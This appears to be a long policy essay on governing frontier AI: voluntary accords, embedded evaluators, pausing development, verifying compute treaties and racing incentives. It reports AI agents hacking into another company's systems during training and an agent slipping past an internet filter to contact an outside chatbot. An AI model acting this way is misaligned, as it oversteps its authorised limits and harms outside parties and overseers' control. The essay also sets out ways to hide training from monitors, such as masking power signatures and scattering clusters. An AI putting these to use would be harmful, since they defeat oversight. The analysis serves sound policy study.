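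### A rule made after one incident

Reason reports concerns that the Act is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The text predates the disclosure of the attack, so this is probably wrong about the drafting. But critics had better grounds than they knew for the wider worry that a rule written with one emergency in mind will fit the next one badly, because the Act may not even cover the July attack. It excludes structured testing and may not reach a model that its developer never offered to customers.

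Thierer also thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against an intrusion. The events of July support him, because nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack stopped. He is less convincing about the attack itself. OpenAI had not directed its agents to break into another company, but Thierer described a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". He said this about a month before OpenAI and METR published their reports.

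Other critics want lawmakers to start from harms that have already appeared. Lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida's news site describe an imagined attack in which an AI disables air traffic control and locks out its operators. They conclude that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, accepts that new technology sometimes needs new law but argues that, more often, the instinct to legislate "outruns its justification".

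Waiting to regulate AI is also risky. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate, which supports the critics' case. But they also note that epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than flu, and warn that experts who misjudge a fast trend may see it too late to respond. Lawmakers can allow for what they don't know by letting officials update a rule, as Lieu's bill would do every year. That gives officials more discretion, however, and Thierer fears that they could abuse a kill switch.

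### The false baseline

Thierer's most original objection is that a legal standard would become a "lowest common denominator" and create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies would do only enough to satisfy the government instead of competing to be safest.

If a law required developers to be able to shut a model down within an hour, an engineer might still ask for money to cut the time to one minute. Without the law, her manager would have to decide whether an hour was safe. Under the law, he could reply that the company already complies, and its lawyers could say the same in court if something went wrong.

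This could well happen, but experience with SB 53 suggests it is not inevitable. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which went beyond the law's requirements to publish plans and report incidents. They were under heavy public pressure at the time, so their example is little evidence of what companies would do under less pressure. Thierer's argument also assumes that companies already do more than a law would require. A legal minimum matters most for the developer that would otherwise do the least, and rivals' higher standards do not protect the public from that developer.

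### Trump, Sacks and Huang

President Trump's main reason for resisting regulation is national power. In the foreword to his AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reproduces, he called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins". He also values the industry for its contribution to growth and has vowed not to "stifle" it.

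Thierer partly shares the worry about rivals, since American law "does not govern Chinese systems". Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that dropping safeguards does not secure a lasting lead and endangers every country in the race.

Trump's administration has sometimes intervened in the AI industry. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In the same month, although it opposed general rules, the administration took the drastic step of imposing the export controls that removed two Anthropic models from the market.

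David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, emphasizes companies' own responsibility and thinks those that want to slow down can simply do so. After six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September, he said they were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On the same day, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips developers need to build larger models, gave a commercial reason for companies to be careful: "Safety is how trust is earned." He meant that trust and innovation do not conflict. Someone could believe this and still support a regulator, so the remark is not an argument against a law.

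A reliable agreement with China would weaken Trump's objection. But Sacks could still say that the companies should answer for their own products, and Thierer would still expect a legal minimum to discourage companies from doing better.

### Existing law and competition

Opponents of new regulators still want the law to apply to AI. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that regulation should be technology-neutral and that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. Under this principle, a law against breaking into computers applies equally whether the intruder used an AI agent or a keyboard.

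The July attack fits criminal law poorly, because American law on computer intrusion mostly punishes people who deliberately enter a system without permission, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to do so. A negligence claim fits better. The person suing would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by continuing the test after the alert of 27 June. The threat of damages gives every developer a reason to look for weaknesses beforehand, and no official has to guess which precautions will matter. But a company can pay only as much as it owns. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more than most developers could pay.

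Competition could also reward safety. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes how it works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks Anthropic's own standard is far too low. He also points out that a company has to stay near the front to lead by example, so the race to the top speeds up the race to superintelligence, a tension Amodei admits.

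### The White House accord

The companies' voluntary commitments took their most public form on 29 September 2026. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. The document is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
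- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that staff fix any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the pledge to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which closely describes what happened in July. The accord also covers training, which Lieu's bill does not mention. An internal team with real authority might have acted on OpenAI's alert in June.

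However, nobody can make a company keep the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* reports that it has no force in federal law, sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. Each company can choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so one company's audit could be easier to pass than another's.

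The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might still pursue a company that falsely told its customers it was keeping the accord. The commission has opened an inquiry into AI laboratories, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But the offence would be the false statement, which the company could avoid by not claiming to keep the accord.

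Much of the accord repeats earlier promises. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) records that by July 2024 sixteen companies had signed the voluntary commitments President Biden first obtained in 2023, which already included outside testing. Amodei called the new accord "a start". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, says in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the danger. The accord leaves legislation open, stating that it "may make sense" to turn its four steps into law over time.

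### Pacing the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, named a position between self-policing and a strict regulator, and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. Pacing means that developers keep training new models but advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Its proponents also want governments to act.

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their risks then to learning human psychology from bacteria. He says two developments changed his mind. AI began to help build its own successors, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also saw from the attack on Hugging Face what a more capable swarm of agents might do if it behaved no better. Current models behave badly in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra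 year or two would now be useful.

His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

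Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting the idea, but Musk's version was narrower. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not have prevented the July attack, which came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

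Amodei still wants legislation. He asks governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, but argues in passages quoted by The Indian Express that companies should set standards in the meantime because laws take time. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 he had gone further, calling for compulsory outside tests and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. That proposal, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft designs before they enter service, is close to what Thierer opposes.

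In November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race, had just made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would help preserve its lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, but it has no bearing on whether the pace is too fast.

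### Whether the evaluators have arrived

Anthropic and OpenAI have both appointed embedded evaluators, on different terms. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. But a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, the non-profit that investigated the July attack. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

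METR has six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them than nobody. Amodei borrowed the idea of resident examiners from banks, which have whole teams of them.

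OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, after Altman promised in September to match Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is the fourth evaluator.

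Apollo Research's terms leave OpenAI with much control over what evaluators can publish. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish something an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may tell readers so. An evaluator could therefore report that OpenAI had withheld something without being able to say what it was.

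In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

Embedded evaluators could still see what ordinary tests miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of a finished model could not have caught the July attack, which arose much earlier in development. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Under a voluntary scheme, companies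 decide how much access and funding evaluators get and whether to act on what they find.

### The record of voluntary restraint

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety policies before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the leading American developers published a policy, but several signatories missed the deadline. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody else had the power to decide whether a model had crossed one.

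Anthropic's policy had contained a stricter promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped it in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise. Miotti and Wasil had warned in 2023 that companies' policies would allow this.

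Companies did stop some work later that year. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. It also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta also delayed a model over safety and security, and Anthropic did the same in early December.

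Supporters of voluntary restraint can fairly claim that these measures went further than the bills in Congress would have required. The companies stopped training as well as public use, without a court order or a dispute over whether an incident met a legal definition. Some of the decisions were expensive. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Engineers who know a system can also choose what to stop more precisely than a government department can.

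Critics can answer that OpenAI stopped only after its agents did something alarming. It let the test continue after the June alert, and the New York Times reported that its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next escape that led to a pause came just over three weeks later.

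On balance, the record supports the critics on the point that matters most for regulation. Companies restrained themselves when a failure was public and their reputations were at stake, and they deserve credit for those pauses. Anthropic's change of policy in February, before the summer's alarm, is better evidence of what a company does when restraint might mean losing the lead. A legal duty would be most useful in that situation, if officials could write one that fits the danger better than Lieu's bill fits the attack on Hugging Face.

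## Whether compliance with an international agreement can be checked

A government that limits its own AI companies takes a risk if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Every international plan for frontier AI therefore depends on verification. Inspectors would have to check what known data centres are doing and also search for undeclared computing power. The search is harder and has had less attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on the chips inspectors already know about.

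### Why inspectors would count chips

A copy of a model's weights, training data or algorithms fits on a few disks, but chips are much harder to hide. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, follows a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues in listing the properties that make computing hardware a good target for regulation. It is detectable, because a large training run needs a building full of chips with heavy power and cooling. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from someone but can't take back an algorithm that people have already read. It is also quantifiable, and few companies make it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three companies make the fast memory that these chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

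The number of chips limits how much computation a training run can use in a given time. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would need roughly 29,000 H100s, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft treaty, would need about 290.

Counting chips does not show whether a model is dangerous. The UN board says current techniques for studying a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove its properties to others. It thinks inspectors could verify simpler facts now or soon, such as how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how much of it goes to training, and whether the developer followed an agreed testing procedure.

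### Chip registers and sales records

A register would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check their recorded locations. This could work well for new chips because few factories make them. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

Records of the chips already sold are less complete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

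Some tracking technology is already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a company has and where they are. The tool covers a tiny share of the world's stock of processors; CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the number at more than 100,000.

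The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make chip tracking compulsory. Chip makers could use inspections, sworn statements from customers, or signals that a chip sends about its location when it connects to a network. Signals are the hardest to evade, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which adds that a Georgetown University research centre also found them the cheapest. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass,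 but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible.

A register of chip owners also misses those who rent chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of buying their own. The UN board describes a way to close this gap that it considers technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check for that notice before renting out enough chips to train such a model.

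### Satellite images and electricity records

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so an observer can look for the cooling equipment. The table shows what is visible, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how much training each site could do if it ran at the same 40 per cent of full speed.

| Size of site (H100s or equivalent) | Power | Training possible in 100 days (FLOP) | What an outsider could see |
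|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | A very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can photograph a site without the host government's permission. An image-recognition program built by Joshua Clymer identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. A site with the 290 chips needed for a run at the MIRI cap would use far less than 10 megawatts, so satellites could not reliably find it.

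Electricity records have a similar limit because cryptocurrency mines and large cold stores, like data centres, use power steadily day and night. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But it has between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much power. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile government could forbid.

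These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. However, their estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

### Inspectors and power meters on site

Inspectors at a known data centre could count the chips against the register, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and install tamper-evident cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a rack looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. The MIRI draft treaty would begin by stationing inspectors beside the chips.

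A power meter might help inspectors tell whether a site is training a model. During training, chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this cycle even when its speed changes. It needs only a meter on the building's power supply, outside the operator's control. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of unhidden training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases. At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to judge longer periods.

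The researchers then tested eight ways to hide the beat. Only varying the amount of work widely from one step to the next defeated the detector, concealing up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

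The results are promising, but the power data came from a mathematical model and the researchers have not tested the detector at a real data centre. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could set it off. The meter also cannot show which model a developer is training or whether the developer has tested it for safety.

### Reports signed by the chips

A chip could provide much more detail by recording its own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software would log what the chip did and sign the log with a secret key that the owner cannot read or change. An inspector could then confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data.

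Basic versions of these features exist, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would stop a determined state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technology of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have little reason to trust a report signed by a chip designed by an American company.

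The experts the UN board consulted disagreed about whether such hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach large-scale production, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms that would be useful for a treaty still need research or remain speculative, and that those ready for use would be of little use for one.

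Inspectors could use separate devices on a data centre's cables instead of relying on its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors could then compare the record with the work the operator had declared. The method is still a research proposal, and it would not find undeclared clusters.

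### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors could also test a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating part of the training. Suppose a company declares that it used certain data and hands over copies of the model's weights saved during training. The inspectors choose two consecutive copies at random, start from the earlier one and repeat the training steps between them on their own computers. If the result is close to the later copy, that part of the account is probably true.

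Checking a random sample of training segments requires far less computing than repeating the whole run. If 5 per cent of the segments were false and each check was reliable, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 per cent were false, the chance would be about 6 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a largely invented training history than at detecting a small secret addition to a real one.

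Checks are not fully reliable yet, because a developer might construct false data that reproduces the expected result. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better tests for such forgeries. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the developer had declared all its work. They could use power readings to estimate how much computing the chips had done, and compare that with what the declared work should have required. A large difference would suggest a secret run, but a small run could fall within the estimate's margin of error.

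### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can reveal violations at any stage, including at sites inspectors don't know about. Governments can also set up whistleblower programmes quickly, since these need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should see some of what their employer has declared and receive rewards for reporting violations. They also suggest that all employees meet inspectors regularly in person, so that nobody attracts suspicion by doing so.

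Developing a frontier model usually involves many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. But if a government assigned the work to 20 people it trusted and watched closely, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Such a small team becomes more plausible as AI does more of the engineering.

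Interviews might expose people who give inconsistent accounts, though nobody knows how well a trained group could lie. National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, so other governments may struggle to check its reports.

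Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. For example, hiding a chip from a register requires accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. The researchers think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but they expect violators to be able to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

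### How a compute threshold erodes

Even perfect chip counting would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, 100 times the cap in a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches the cap after log 100 ÷ log *r* years, and a developer could then create the ability without breaking the limit.

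The table also gives the time until 10,000 H100s could produce the ability in 100 days, since satellites may miss sites smaller than that.

| Yearly fall in computing required | Years until the ability needs only 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Sixteenfold | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The threefold rate is close to a tenfold fall every two years, an estimate by other researchers cited in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the 2023 paper on four kinds of international body. The two higher rates are assumptions about faster progress. Nobody can be sure which will be closest to the future rate. The tenfold figure describes how quickly a general level of performance becomes cheaper, and a particular dangerous ability might follow a different path. The fall could speed up if AI systems do AI research, or slow down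 if a treaty limits experiments. Better chips would make compliance harder to check, because a smaller site could then do the same training.

The simplest response is to keep lowering the cap. At the threefold rate, it would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within 4.2 years just to offset better algorithms. Three H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 100 days, and no method described so far could find three hidden chips. Starting with a higher cap would delay this problem, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their bans at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

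The MIRI researchers would slow the erosion of the cap by restricting research on algorithms. If the restrictions reduced the yearly fall in the computing needed from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the cap would hold for about 11 years instead of 4.2. But such research is even harder to verify than training. A good idea may come from a few people with modest equipment, and once they publish it, nobody can withdraw it. Baker and colleagues suggest a narrower rule against algorithm experiments that use a lot of computing, which would leave evidence that inspectors could find.

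Regulators could instead base the rules on what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that rules based on training compute will eventually need support from capability tests. Such a test would identify a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it, but inspectors would have to know that the model existed, and they could test it only after it had been trained. That may be soon enough for a rule about releasing models, but it is too late for a treaty that aims to prevent dangerous models from being created.

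Baker and colleagues doubt that any of these measures could prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to study the newest AI abilities and build defences before those abilities spread. This is the most realistic goal, though it will not satisfy people who believe that no defence against a superintelligence is possible.

### Hidden clusters, scattered training and military sites

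A government that wanted a secret cluster could put it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Some researchers worry that it could also put one on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether sonar, heat sensors or cameras could find clusters there. It starts from the premise that nobody knows whether such clusters could be big enough to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build underwater, so a government that hired one would expose its secret to that company's staff.

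Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each could perform a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, if slow connections between them did not waste too much time. Each site would look like an ordinary commercial building from above. Registers and whistleblowers would be more useful than satellites, since the developer would still need 30,000 chips and people to run them. The MIRI draft's ban on keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would partly address this problem by making each of the 30 sites illegal in itself.

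Chips sold before a treaty would remain a weakness for years. A million missing chips could in theory perform more than 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which is above even the highest proposed cap, though one owner is unlikely to hold them all. If governments tracked all new production, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors could concentrate on finding the chips already hidden. That is a good reason to start tracking before any treaty is ready.

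Military projects are also hard to check, because defence ministries would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect their computers. But if a treaty exempted military sites, violators could put their chips there, since the same chips can train civilian or military models. One compromise is to register and count military chips like any others while restricting what inspectors learn about their use. This could limit the total size of military training but would not reveal its purpose. Even with full access, inspectors might miss specialised weapons software, because it often needs little computing.

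### Protecting secrets during inspection

Verification could give a rival access to a developer's weights and training methods, which are worth stealing. The list of data centres is also sensitive because an enemy could use it to choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

Inspectors could use a jointly guarded room to test a model without taking it away. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspectors supply and secure the computers, while the developer controls the room and everything that leaves it. The developer brings in the model, the computers run the agreed tests, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out, which makes it hard to smuggle out the model's weights. The developer would have to search the inspectors as they left and might need to shield the room against radio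 signals. Inspectors would want to keep some test questions secret so that the developer could not prepare the model for them.

The UN board suggests larger neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together and use for sensitive computing. Confidential computing, a hardware feature, applies the same idea on a smaller scale by letting two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The British AI Security Institute has used it in a trial of safety tests with Anthropic. The UN board warns that confidential computing probably would not withstand every attack a state could mount.

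A power meter or network recorder used for monitoring could contain a hidden transmitter. To reduce this risk, both sides could agree on one simple, published design, keep the devices off the internet and take a random sample apart to check for added parts. They would need to develop and test such devices together, and governments have barely started. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed in September has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues consider how the two countries could cooperate on verification research that both would trust, but say that practical arrangements still need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry.

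### What a standards regime and a full halt would need

A standards regime can tolerate some mistakes. Most developers it covers want to sell their models around the world, which they can't do in secret. Governments could begin with registers, reports from cloud companies, site visits and whistleblower programmes, all of which are possible now. These would reveal most large training runs, including those for models that a company never plans to release. Proving that a company runs the same model that inspectors tested would be harder, and would require re-run samples or trustworthy chip reports. If governments found that a company had cheated, they could still withdraw its certificate and require new tests.

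A full halt leaves less room for error, because its supporters believe that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If inspectors can measure the computation at a site of 10,000 H100s only to within 10 per cent, the operator could divert 1,000 chips undetected and perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. This would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is more than three times the MIRI cap.

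Inspectors could check a halt more easily if it required owners to switch off their chips, because confirming that a building has no power is much simpler than working out what its computers are calculating. The MIRI draft loses most of this advantage because it lets people keep using existing models. That makes the treaty easier to accept, but inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training at every large site.

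The low cap gives inspectors a margin of safety. A secret run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably produce a model no more dangerous than some that companies have already released, so inspectors could miss a few small violations without disaster. But they would need to catch any run large enough to create a superintelligence. If that takes 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the violator would need tens of thousands of chips for several months, and today's methods would have a fair chance of finding them. That chance would shrink every year as algorithms improved, and nobody knows whether 10²⁶ is the right figure.

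## Whether the United States, China and other states would join and comply

Even with perfect inspections, a government deciding whether to sign an agreement would still weigh what it could gain by winning the AI race against what it could gain by ending it. The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the world's leading models and either country could defeat an agreement by staying out.

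### The incentive to race

Suppose two states, Veldara and Kessin, can each restrain their AI companies or let them race. The states and the numbers here are invented. If both states restrain their companies, each state gains 3. If only one lets its companies race, that state gains 5 and the other gains 0. If both let their companies race, each state gains 1.

Veldara does better by racing, whatever Kessin does. If Kessin holds back, Veldara gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Kessin races, Veldara gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for Kessin, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

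Now suppose that if either state races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster that leaves each state with −10 instead of the gains above. A state that races alone then expects 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*. The table shows Veldara's expected result in all four cases.

| | Kessin restrains | Kessin races |
|---|---|---|
| Veldara restrains | 3 | −10*q* |
| Veldara races | 5 − 15*q* | 1 − 11*q* |

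If Kessin restrains, Veldara does better by restraining too when 3 is more than 5 − 15*q*, which means *q* is above 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If Kessin races, Veldara still does better by racing, because Kessin has already created the danger and restraint would only make Veldara fall behind as well.

If *q* is above 13 per cent, an agreement is possible, but each state has to trust the other to keep it. Veldara puts the chance that Kessin will comply at *p*. Restraint is then the better choice for Veldara if *p* is greater than (1 − *q*) ÷ (14*q* − 1).

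| Risk of disaster if anyone races | Confidence needed that the other side complies |
|---|---|
| 10% | No level is enough |
| 15% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 22% |

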